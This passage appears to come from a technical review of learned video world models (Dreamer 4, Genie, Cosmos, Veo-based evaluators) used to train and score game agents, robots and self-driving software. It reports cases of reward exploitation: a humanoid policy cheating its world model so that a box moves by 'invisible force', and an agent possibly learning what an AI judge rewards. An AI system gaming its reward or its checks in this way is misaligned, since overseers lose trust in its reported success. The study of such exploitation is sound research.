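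The 0.7% for diamonds means seven games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. It was still the first time an agent had learned to obtain diamonds from standard recordings alone. During the test, the agent followed a list of 25 subtasks that people had written, beginning with ten logs and ending with the diamond. The result shows that an agent can use many skills learned in a model in sequence when someone else supplies the plan.

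Hafner and colleagues also tested the model without the agent, by asking a person to play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. In the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft, the player completed only five. Oasis failed at the building tasks because, after the player had placed a few blocks, the video showed large structures that the player had not built. This error is a form of over-optimism, since the video can show more progress on a task than the player has made.

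This test shows that Dreamer 4's predictions depend on the player's actions. But 16 tasks are a small sample, and a person trying to build a wall is not looking for errors in the physics. Training a policy effectively searches for such errors over a very large number of rollouts. Good results with a human player are therefore weak evidence that a policy trained in the model will not exploit its errors.

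The model's memory is a clearer limit, because its predictions depend on only the last 9.6 seconds of play. A furnace the player left behind a minute ago may be gone when they turn around. Items in the inventory can also become unclear or change. When the agent succeeded in reaching a diamond, it took about 21 minutes, roughly 130 times the length of the model's memory. The model was good enough for practising short skills, but not for checking a complete plan for getting a diamond. Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game".

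Most video comes without any record of the actions behind it, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many such records a model needs. They trained a version on all of the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On one measure of how closely the generated frames matched the real ones, this closed 85% of the gap between a model trained without actions and one trained with all of them, and on another measure it closed the whole gap. The model could also predict the effects of actions, somewhat less accurately, in regions of the game where it had seen only video. Learned models might therefore extend verifier coverage to activities that people have filmed without recording the actions. However, these comparisons covered only 16 frames, less than a second of play.

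### A humanoid robot and a box that moved by itself

Dreamer 4's policy started from human behaviour and was penalised for departing from it. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies from scratch and without such a penalty, entirely inside models learned from recordings of real robots. In the hardest of their three tasks, a Unitree G1 humanoid had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table.

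Their world model learned from 16.5 hours of "play", in which the robot interacted with its surroundings without a set goal. A reward head scored each predicted frame by whether it resembled frames a person had labelled as showing the task. An imagined attempt lasted 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds.

The policy soon learned to cheat. In one rollout, it moved the hand into the pose for lifting, and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer by what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force". The reward head probably scored both as successes because the final frames showed a hand holding or approaching a box.

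Amigo and colleagues repaired the model by running the cheating policy on the real robot. The real box stayed where it was, and the recordings gave the model examples of what happens after those movements. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.2 and 1 hour of data in each round and 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they restarted from the model trained on the original play data and trained it further on everything collected so far, with a new reward head. In the rollouts they show from the repaired model, the box no longer moves by itself.

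People also used a virtual-reality headset to act inside the model and find situations it predicted badly, then collected more real data in those situations.

The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations lifted it in 7, a difference too small to show that training in the model worked better than imitation. The result does show that a policy can learn to grasp a real object without a hand-built model of the object's behavior or demonstrations to copy. The gap was wider on a task where a four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal. The policy trained in the model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, while the imitating policy brought the cube close to the goal in 6 but never got it fully inside.

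Even with a good model, the training algorithm mattered. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in the same repaired model and with the same reward head lifted the real box only once in 10 attempts. Amigo and colleagues' method uses the large model to generate frames and a second, much smaller model to estimate how a slight change in each action would alter the outcome. When the small model also generated the frames, the resulting policies failed every real attempt at all three tasks.

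The small model was also overconfident. Amigo and colleagues compared the variation in each model's predictions with the size of its errors. The variation was about 28% of the error for the small model and 67% for the large one. A penalty based on this variation, like the uncertainty penalties that other researchers use against exploitation, would have been too small on average for both models.

The study gives no real-world success rate for a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so it is unclear how much the repairs mattered. It also doesn't show that an eighth round would have found nothing to repair. The method requires people to run a policy they already know is defective on the real system. This does little harm when a robot's hand misses a box, but it would be a dangerous way to repair a model of motorway driving.

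### Repairing a model without real trials

Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid such trials by repairing the model from comparisons of imagined rollouts. Their method targets errors such as a box jumping into a robot's hand.

Their experiments suggest that trying to repair a model with poorly chosen data can make it worse. They took a model of the puzzle Sokoban that had already learned most of the rules and trained it further on 100,000 comparisons. When the comparisons were spread evenly across all situations, the model's average error rose from 0.038 to 0.043, apparently because the new training overwrote some of what it had learned. When they were concentrated on situations where the model was uncertain, the error fell to 0.026.

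The same number of comparisons also improved predictions less in larger environments. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correct predictions rose from 84% to 97% on 5-by-5 mazes, but only from 88% to 95% on 20-by-20 mazes. Each comparison covered a single step, because errors accumulate over longer rollouts and make the answers less informative. The maze tests measured the model's errors and uncertainty, but not whether a policy trained in the repaired model would still find a way to cheat.

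### Better robot policies from imagined practice

In 2026, several groups reported that practice in a learned model had improved policies on real robots. Most start with a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The policy first learns from demonstrations, then practises in a video world model while a learned judge scores the results.

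Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, applied this recipe to a humanoid that walks to a table and moves bottles and a basket. They trained the first version of the policy in a hand-built simulator, then ran it on the real robot until they had ten successes and ten failures for each task. They used these 20 recordings, along with simulated ones, to adapt the video model to the real room. The simulated recordings deliberately included missed grasps, slips and collisions, so the model was trained on many failures. They then trained the policy in 480 imagined episodes per task, and its average success rate on the real robot rose from 23% to 75%.

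Reinforcement learning on real-robot data reached only 48%, but it used the same 20 recordings per task as the world model. The comparison therefore shows only that a world model can get more out of a small amount of real experience. Unlimited real practice might still work as well as imagined practice, or better.

The system also kept the hand-built simulator's physics engine, which calculated how the robot's joints moved. The video model predicted only what the camera would see. Chen and colleagues preferred the video model for the final practice because a policy can exploit a hand-built simulator too, if the simulated scene doesn't quite match the real one.

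Other groups report gains of different sizes. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, trained one policy for six tasks with one or two robot arms. *Physical Canvas* (2026) uses a model that predicts touch as well as vision, and *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a policy with feedback from a world model. The table gives average success on real robots:

| Study | Real tasks | Before | After |
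|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 23% | 75% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 43% | 75% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | 39% | 56% |
| *Physical Canvas* | 4 | 59% | 71% |

The tasks and robots differ, so the table can't rank the methods, and in all four studies the researchers were testing their own methods. Still, the gains appeared on real robots, where a policy that had only learned to exploit errors in its model would not have improved.

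*Physical Canvas* also trained a weaker policy. Its average rose from 11% to 19%, but it never succeeded at two of the four tasks, before or after the practice. This kind of training strengthens behaviour that sometimes works, so it may do little on tasks where the policy never succeeds.

The quality of the model also matters. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trained the same starting policy in two world models, with the same amount of practice in each. The model that followed the robot's actions more faithfully improved the policy on all four real tasks. With the other model, the policy either didn't improve or got worse on two of them. The final success rates, each based on 25 attempts, differed by 12 to 24 percentage points.

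Long tasks remain difficult. Zhou and colleagues had a robot pack a phone into a box and close the lid, which takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds. When the model simulated the task from the beginning, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overestimated how many attempts would complete the later stages. The original policy packed the real phone in 6 of 20 attempts. Training on these simulated rollouts raised that to 10, or 11 when the policy also received a reward for each stage.

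Zhou and colleagues then divided the task into four stages and started each imagined rollout from a real recording of the beginning of a stage. These shorter rollouts, similar to those Janner and colleagues used, raised the result to 15 successes in 20 attempts. The improvement also depended on how often the policy practiced each stage. When it practiced the stages only as often as it would naturally reach them, it succeeded in just 4 of 20 attempts, mostly because it failed to close the lid. No imagined rollout covered the whole task, so the model never had to predict whether a complete attempt would succeed.

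*WorldSample* (2026) trains a robot on a mix of generated experience and new real experience that the robot collects as it practises. Its average success rate over five real tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for a leading method that uses only real experience.

When a hand-built simulator exists, researchers can measure how much is lost by using a learned one instead. Zhou and colleagues did this with two simulated tasks, adjusting a bottle and ringing a bell. Practice in the learned model raised the policy's success rates from 71% and 73% to 92% and 94%. Unlimited practice in the simulator gave 95% and 99%, but practice limited to the learned model's data budget gave only 69% and 79%. The learned model was a fairly good substitute here, and most useful when real experience was scarce.

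*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compared seven world models in the same way. Policies trained in each of them beat the imitation-only policy but fell short of policies trained in the simulator. In a small test on a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the models completed 25% and 30% of the task on average, compared with 10% for imitation alone. Each simulated score is the highest the policy reached during training, so a policy that later got worse by exploiting its model would keep its earlier, higher score.

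## Genie 3 and Cosmos: interactive worlds generated as video

The learned models that trained those robots and game-playing agents each covered one game or a few tasks. A model would have to cover far more to replace hand-built verifiers more widely, and two families of video world models are designed for that breadth. Genie, from Google DeepMind, turns a text description or picture into a world that a person or agent can move around in. Cosmos, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a set of models that developers can adapt to their own robots and cars.

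### How a video model produces the next frame

Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, describe a loop that runs once per frame. As in Dreamer 4, one network compresses each frame into a grid of numbers, here called a latent frame, and another turns random noise into the next latent frame, given the earlier ones and the player's latest key press. A decoder converts the result into a picture, and the new latent frame joins the history for the next prediction. With z for latent frames and a for actions, each step draws z_{t+1} from

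p(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t, a_t).

The model has to learn which parts of the picture an action controls. An arrow key should move the robot and leave the trees where they are. Genie 2 strengthens this control with classifier-free guidance, a technique that compares a prediction made with the action to one made without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without action + g × (prediction with action − prediction without action), with g > 1.

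This makes the controls more responsive, but it might also exaggerate an action's effect. That hardly matters in a game, but in a check on a robot's plan, it could make a weak push look like a strong one.

A game engine, by contrast, keeps a list of every object, with its position and condition, and draws each frame from that list. If a player locks a door and walks away, a program can check the list an hour later and see that the door is still locked. Genie 2 has only the frames and the actions, so it has no such record. The earlier frames only make the door likely to stay shut in later ones.

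*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two formulas to separate the state of the world from the video that records it. The state changes according to w_{t+1} ~ T(· | w_t, a_t), where a_t is an action, and a camera with settings π_t records a frame x_t ~ O(· | w_t, π_t). Each frame shows only part of the state, so a model can learn to produce convincing frames without recovering the state behind them. The paper therefore distinguishes a coherent video from a consistent world. If a mug slides smoothly through a wall, the video is coherent because each frame follows closely from the last, but the world it shows is not consistent.

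The missing state matters most when something goes out of view. Suppose an agent in a generated house puts a key in a drawer and returns after the model's memory of the drawer has run out. The model has to generate the drawer's contents without a record of them. If people in its training videos usually find what they look for, the key will probably be there. The model generates the contents of rooms the agent has never entered in the same way. This makes it a poor test of a plan for finding a lost key, because the key has no location until it appears in the video.

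Leaving out the explicit state also has advantages. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, compare their model with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which let a viewer move through a scene but require an explicit three-dimensional representation of it. They argue that Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic and varied because the model creates them frame by frame. NVIDIA's Jim Fan predicts that such models will one day absorb all the complexity of a game engine, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Such world models are attractive for verifier coverage because nobody has to write the rules of each new world.

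### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Genie 1 (2024) generated two-dimensional worlds. It learned from videos without recorded player actions by inferring a small set of possible actions from the changes between frames. Genie 2, announced in December 2024, generated three-dimensional worlds from a single picture. They could last up to a minute, though most of the published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* gives Genie 2's resolution as 360p and reports that the model often started to hallucinate well before the minute was up. Parker-Holder and colleagues included some failures in their announcement, such as a ghost appearing in a garden while the player does nothing.

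Genie 3 followed in August 2025. Google DeepMind reports that it runs in real time at 720p and 24 frames per second, that its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. In the company's example, trees beside a ruined temple look the same after going out of view and coming back.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that generating a world frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video at once, because errors compound. Three minutes at 24 frames per second takes 4,320 predictions. By the worst-case formula for a yes-or-no outcome, the single-step error would have to be about one in 84,000 to keep the error in the predicted chance of success below 5 percentage points over that many steps. "Largely consistent" describes how the world looks to a viewer, and no measurement of single-step error exists for it.

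The newest version, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, including speech, and users can change the world by typing while it runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. This seems inconsistent with the "few minutes" claimed for Genie 3, unless the doubling refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists only a few minutes of continuous interaction.

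The company publishes a list of limitations for each model, and most of the items have carried over:

| Limitation | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction lasts only a few minutes | Listed | Listed |
| Interactions between several agents are hard to model | Listed | Listed |
| Real places are not perfectly accurate | Listed | Listed |
| Text is often legible only if the prompt supplies it | Listed | Listed |
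| Agents can perform only a limited range of actions | Listed | Not listed |
| Details and objects can shift or drift over time | Not listed | Listed |
| Sound is not always accurate | Not listed | Listed |

The drift gets worse as a simulation runs longer, as the user moves around, or after several complicated edits. Genie 3 had the same problem of accumulating errors, so the drift probably isn't new in Genie 4. The difficulty with several agents is more serious for open-ended tasks, which usually involve other people.

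Google has slowly widened access to Genie. Genie 3 was first open only to a small group of academics and creators. In January 2026, Google opened a web version called Project Genie to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States, with a limit of 60 seconds per world (Shrivastava, 2026, *Google rolls out Project Genie*). On 18 November 2026, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that eligible Ultra subscribers could use Genie 4. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan can join a waitlist, and Genie 3 sessions now last three minutes, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026). Google also plans to give some early partners API access. Outside researchers need that kind of access to test the model systematically, because a fidelity study takes thousands of controlled rollouts.

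### SIMA agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind has tested its SIMA agent in these worlds. SIMA plays three-dimensional games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. In a Genie 2 world with two doors, researchers told it to open the red one or the blue one. In Genie 3, researchers again chose the goals, and the model received the agent's movements but not the goal. Similarly, the task doesn't influence the frames that Dreamer 4 predicts.

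These were demonstrations, without success rates. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) measured the performance of a stronger version of the agent, built on Google's Gemini model, in ordinary games. The team judged success in three ways. In research environments, a program read the true positions of objects. In commercial games, which don't expose that information, a program looked for messages on the screen, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. Where neither was possible, five people judged each video.

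Genie 3 has no list of object positions that could be used to check whether an agent completed a task. Reading on-screen text is also unreliable, since Genie 3 often produces legible text only when the prompt supplies it. The remaining option is to judge success by watching the video. SIMA 2 could walk to particular landmarks in a range of generated landscapes and cities, but the SIMA Team assessed this qualitatively. In Minecraft, which the agent had also not trained on, the team could count results, and the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

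SIMA 2 also learned its skills mostly in hand-built games. It trained first on recordings of human players, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a verification function. Its success in Genie 3 therefore shows that skills from hand-built worlds can carry over to a generated one. For a learned simulator to replace hand-built ones, skills learned in the generated world would have to carry over to a game or a robot.

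The SIMA Team used one copy of Gemini to propose tasks that look achievable from the agent's current position, and another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. Under the scoring instructions, attempts score higher for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The team adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

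In ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to the agent, scores on a fixed set of tasks rose from round to round until all were above 50. On some tasks the agent scored higher than recordings of human players. This could mean that it played better, or that it had learned to do things the judge rewards, such as moving more directly than people do. The scores alone don't show which, because the agent was trained on them. But ASKA is a hand-built game, so anyone can check the judge's scores against the state of the game, for example by looking for collected berries in the inventory.

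The SIMA Team also applied this method in worlds generated by Genie 3. Learned models generate the tasks and the world, act as the agent, and judge its performance. If the video wrongly shows the agent reaching a bridge, the agent will train on the mistake, and only a test outside the generated world could reveal it. The SIMA Team mentions controlling real robots as an eventual possibility, so the experiments so far provide little evidence about whether practice in Genie 3 produces skills that work elsewhere.

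The goal and the world are less separate in Genie 4. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that a Gemini model monitors the scene, breaks a task into steps and checks whether each step has happened. In an early robotics experiment described by Google DeepMind, another Gemini model writes a detailed plan for the robot and sends the steps to Genie 4 as captions during video generation.

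Generating video from captions is a sensible way to illustrate a plan, but it is a flawed test of the plan because the captions can give away the intended result. If the caption says that the gripper lifts the cup, the model is biased toward showing a lifted cup, whether or not the grasp would have held. The checking step could make this worse if the system keeps adjusting the scene until the action appears complete. A fair test would give the model the robot's movements but not the intended result.

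### Cosmos as a set of parts

NVIDIA introduced Cosmos in January 2025 with *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. "Physical AI" is the company's term for robots, self-driving cars and other systems that act in the real world. NVIDIA trains a general video model once, on a very large collection of videos, so that developers can fine-tune it with much less data of their own.

The Cosmos models have different uses in verification. The prediction models generate video from a text description, a picture or a short clip, so they can predict an outcome. The reasoning models answer questions about what a video shows, so they can act as judges. The transfer models turn a rough version of a scene, such as a map of the distance to each surface, into realistic video. When a physics engine supplies the rough version, the engine determines what happens and the transfer model determines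 only how it looks.

A general prediction model can't respond to a particular robot's controls until developers fine-tune it on recordings that pair video with the robot's movements, or with the path of a car. A planner can then use the model to predict what the camera would see if the robot took a given action. Some laboratories use such models to score robot policies.

Ali, Fidler and colleagues (2025), in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, presented version 2.5 of the prediction and transfer models. They report leading results on benchmarks for physical AI, though NVIDIA was assessing its own models. *Cosmos 3* (2026), published in June, describes models that handle several kinds of data. Developers can download several versions, including one that serves as a robot policy. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) followed in November.

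Open models are easier to test than Genie, because anyone can run them thousands of times on the same starting scene. *Cosmos 3* also comes with synthetic datasets of physical interactions, robots, driving and warehouses. Names such as "RobotSim" and "DriveSim" suggest that hand-built simulators produced at least some of this data. If so, the model learned some of its physics from rules that people wrote, and it may be least reliable where no simulator exists.

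NVIDIA's 2025 paper tested how well the models followed physics by comparing their predictions with a physics engine's in eight simple scenes, including falling objects, toppling dominoes and a seesaw. Predictions improved when the model saw several frames instead of one, as expected, since a single frame doesn't show how fast something is moving. But the larger models followed physics no better than the smaller ones, even though their videos looked better.

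### Realistic video and correct physics

That result raises the question of what video models learn when they learn to look realistic. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, an opinion piece, argues that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without knowing any physics. Examples of bad physics are also easy to find, and Jacobs, in *Google expands access to Project Genie, its AI tool*, mentions sequences in which motion or gravity looks unrealistic. Neither article establishes how often a model is wrong or why, which requires controlled experiments.

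In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on clips from a simple two-dimensional simulator. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curved path. Each model predicted the rest of a clip from its first few frames. Because the simulator follows known equations, the researchers could calculate the correct answer for any starting speed and ball size.

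The predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data, but the errors were about ten times as large outside it, and neither a bigger model nor more training clips solved the problem. When a model trained only on fast balls was given a slow one, it tended to speed the ball up. A new speed should have made no difference if the models had learned that a ball with no forces on it keeps its speed.

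The models seemed to copy the most similar training examples. To find out what counted as similar, Kang and colleagues trained a model on combinations such as red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The ball tended to keep its colour and turn into a square. Across several such tests, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. This is close to the wrong order for predicting motion, since a ball's colour doesn't affect where it goes.

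Another experiment in the same study was more encouraging. In scenes that combined several objects, increasing the variety of combinations in the training data from 6 templates to 60 cut the share of generated videos with visible violations of physics from 67% to 10%, on combinations the model had not seen. Genie and Cosmos are trained on far more varied video, so far fewer everyday situations should fall outside their training data. An optimiser can still reach situations that do, and copying a similar training example is most likely to give wrong results there.

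These models were small and worked only with coloured shapes. Physics-IQ, a benchmark from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025), tests large commercial and research models on real footage. The researchers filmed 66 scenes, such as a ball hitting a row of objects or paint spreading on glass, from three angles. A model is given the start of each scene and generates the next five seconds. The benchmark then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos.

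Real events also vary, so the researchers filmed every scene twice and defined a score of 100% as the similarity between the two recordings. None of the models in the original study reached 30%. The scores do not compare all the models on equal terms, because a model that is given several frames has an advantage over one that is given a single picture.

The researchers measured realism separately, by asking a Gemini model which video in a pair was generated and which was real. Its accuracy was lowest for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, at about 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Yet Sora had one of the lowest physics scores, so the Gemini model's judgments of realism would have been a poor guide to whether the physics in Sora's videos was right.

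Scores have risen since. In 2025, MAGI-1's developers reported that their newer model scored 56% when it saw several frames. The original scores therefore don't show how well Genie 4 or Cosmos 3 would do, and 30% is not a ceiling for the technology. Even with higher scores, realism and physical accuracy still need to be measured separately.

Even a high score on Physics-IQ would not be enough to show that the model is a reliable verifier. The benchmark tests how well the model predicts what happens next in ordinary scenes that were not chosen to fool it. The score also averages over the whole picture, whereas a plan's success may depend on one small part of it, such as the centimetre between the gripper and the hem.

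### Driving simulators

The main practical use of these models so far is in developing self-driving cars. Companies have large amounts of recorded driving to train the models on, and the situations they most need to test are rare and too dangerous to stage. A video model can generate these situations, such as a child running into the road in heavy rain, as many times as engineers need.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a specialised driving model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia. Waymo's model generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The driving software uses both, so if they disagreed about a pedestrian's position, the software would face a problem that doesn't occur on the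 road, and its response would provide little evidence of its safety.

The British company Wayve takes another approach with GAIA-3, released in late 2025. The model can start from a recorded drive and generate what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a different path, while everything else in the scene stays as it was. This keeps most of the test tied to real events, but other drivers don't react to the car's new path. If the car brakes hard in the altered version, the car behind it may carry on as it did in the recording, and a collision that a real driver would have avoided counts against the software.

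Adoption by these companies shows that their engineers find the models useful, perhaps for discovering weaknesses that they then confirm in other ways. It isn't evidence that failures are as frequent in simulation as on the road. Suppose a car's software makes a serious mistake once in a million miles, and the simulator wrongly shows one every 10,000 miles. About 100 of every 101 mistakes in the simulator would then be false, but engineers can review and discard those. A simulator that leaves out collisions that would happen on the road would be more dangerous, because nobody would review the missing ones.

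A company could check a driving model against real outcomes by ranking several versions of its software in simulation and comparing that ranking with the versions' records on the road. This works for common events such as hard braking, but for fatal crashes, which matter most, it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving per version.

OmniDreams reduces how much the learned model has to get right by generating the sensor views inside a simulator whose own services handle traffic and physics. The simulator stores every car's position outside the video model, so a program can detect collisions from the positions without a judge watching the video. A car that passes behind a lorry also continues to exist. Chen and colleagues similarly kept a physics engine for their humanoid's joints.

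The verdict can still be wrong if the generated images are inaccurate. The driving software uses them to decide when to brake, so if pedestrians were easier to spot in generated rain than in real rain, the software would look safer than it is. Engineers can measure this effect by regenerating the views from a recorded drive, running the same software on both versions, and comparing when it brakes. The hand-built part also limits the method to domains, such as traffic, where people know how to write a simulator.

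## Scoring robot policies inside video models

Household robots handle cloth, food and many other things that are much harder to model by hand than traffic. Testing their policies on real robots is slow. Evaluating the robot policy OpenVLA, for example, took 2,500 attempts and 100 hours of human work (Ma, Wang et al., 2026, *GigaWorld-1*). Several laboratories now run such tests inside video world models instead. They can check the results fairly directly by running the same policies on real robots and comparing the success rates.

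### How a test works

A test uses the same loop as imagined practice, but without the training. It starts with a real picture from the robot's cameras and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl". The policy chooses movements, the world model generates video of the result, and these two steps repeat for a fixed time. A judge then decides from the video whether the robot has done the task. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text.

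The policy sees only generated frames, so an error in the video can change the policy's behaviour. If a banana drifts 2 cm to the left in the video, the policy will reach for it there. Feeding recorded movements into the video model is an easier test, because the movements stay the same whatever the video shows. Ma and colleagues warn that a model can do well on this easier test and still be a poor evaluator of policies.

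Researchers usually summarise the comparison with a Pearson correlation. If x_i is the real success rate of policy i, y_i is the predicted one, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²].

A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

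Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), shows how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose a model makes these predictions about three policies:

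| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |

The correlation is high, at 0.91, but the model ranks the wrong policy first and all its predictions are far too low. The MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07, because the model reverses the order of two policies whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. Neither measure penalises the model for underestimating success overall.

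### Gemini robots in a version of Veo

Google DeepMind tested this approach in December 2025 with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Veo 2, the company's text-to-video model, on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. The resulting model takes the current camera pictures and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the matching video. It generates four camera views together as tiles of one picture, so an object hidden from one camera may still be visible to another.

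The evaluation covered eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in Spanish. Each generated attempt lasted 8 seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure.

The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, but it underestimated every policy's success. This may be partly because generated videos sometimes contain errors that would spoil a good attempt. In one example, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

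These scenes resembled the recordings used in training. To test less familiar scenes, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the picture from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo 2 to generate the matching views from the other cameras. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built the same scenes in the real world.

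For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. These results are encouraging, but they cover one policy and four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time.

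The model could also rank five policies within each kind of change, except for unfamiliar objects, where all five did so badly that there was little to rank. The videos suggested that many of the failures happened because the policy reached for more familiar objects. When told to pick up a pink brush, for instance, it reached for a banana.

Scoring policies inside video models may be most useful for finding dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, so that nobody could tell from the request and the picture alone whether the robot would act safely. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the generated video, the robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The real robot did the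 same things when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

The study shows that a video model can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. Missed hazards matter more than false alarms, as with driving simulators, but the study gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't establish how many hazards the model would miss.

### Longer attempts and an automatic judge

An eight-second attempt is long enough for a robot to pick up a banana but not to tidy a table, and relying on human judges limits how many attempts a laboratory can score. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended the attempts to 30 seconds and replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI.

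A 30-second attempt is about 450 frames long, so compounding error is a serious problem. Like Dreamer 4, the model has to learn to predict from its own imperfect frames. Generating long videos during training would expose it to those frames, but this is slow and can weaken the link between actions and their effects. If the generated gripper has drifted from its recorded position, the training target still shows the recorded position, so the model learns that the action causes a jump from one to the other.

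Jeon and colleagues use a compromise they call Step Forcing. They add noise to every frame of a recorded clip and have the model remove some of it in a single step. The model then predicts the clean frames, using these slightly wrong frames as the history. In a random share of cases, they skip the denoising and use the noisy recorded frame, which keeps the training tied to what the actions really did. Both parts helped, as shown by a measure of video quality where lower is better. The full method scored 231 for the wrist camera, compared with 259 when the history contained only recorded frames and 294 when it contained only the model's own frames.

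They compared the video model's results with RoboArena, a public ranking of policies based on real-robot tests. They ran eight policies inside the model, starting from the first images of the RoboArena tests. The policies' average scores in the model had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with their RoboArena scores. Estimates from eight policies are uncertain, but even the lower end of a rough 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation is about 0.94. The whole evaluation took 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

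*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, which Jeon, Ye and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, evidently reports the same result as *RoboWorld*. It lists 4,188 attempts, compared with 4,186 in *RoboWorld*, and calls the system WorldArena. This system is different from the WorldArena benchmark, whose second version compared world models as environments for training policies.

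They also edited the opening pictures to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena scores, but nobody tested the robots in a real mine or spacecraft. A video model that failed to simulate how such places affect a robot would also produce roughly the ordinary ranking, so the correlation is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate for those places.

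### How the judge affects the score

WorldGym and WorldEval, two earlier systems for scoring policies in a video model, ask the judge only whether the attempt succeeded. Jeon and colleagues argue that this confuses the policy's failures with the video model's. If the robot picks up the right cup and the cup then vanishes from the video, the policy has done nothing wrong. Their judge therefore uses a scale from 0 to 5:

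| Score | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the video breaks down after contact |
| 3 | The video breaks down at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the right object |
| 1 | The video breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

With this scale, the Spearman correlation with the real ranking was 0.970, compared with 0.922 when the judge gave only a yes or no. The correlation fell to 0.862 when the judge used the scale but could also rely on the wrist camera to decide whether the task was done. The wrist view moves quickly and contains more errors, so the standard instructions limit its use to spotting breakdowns in the video.

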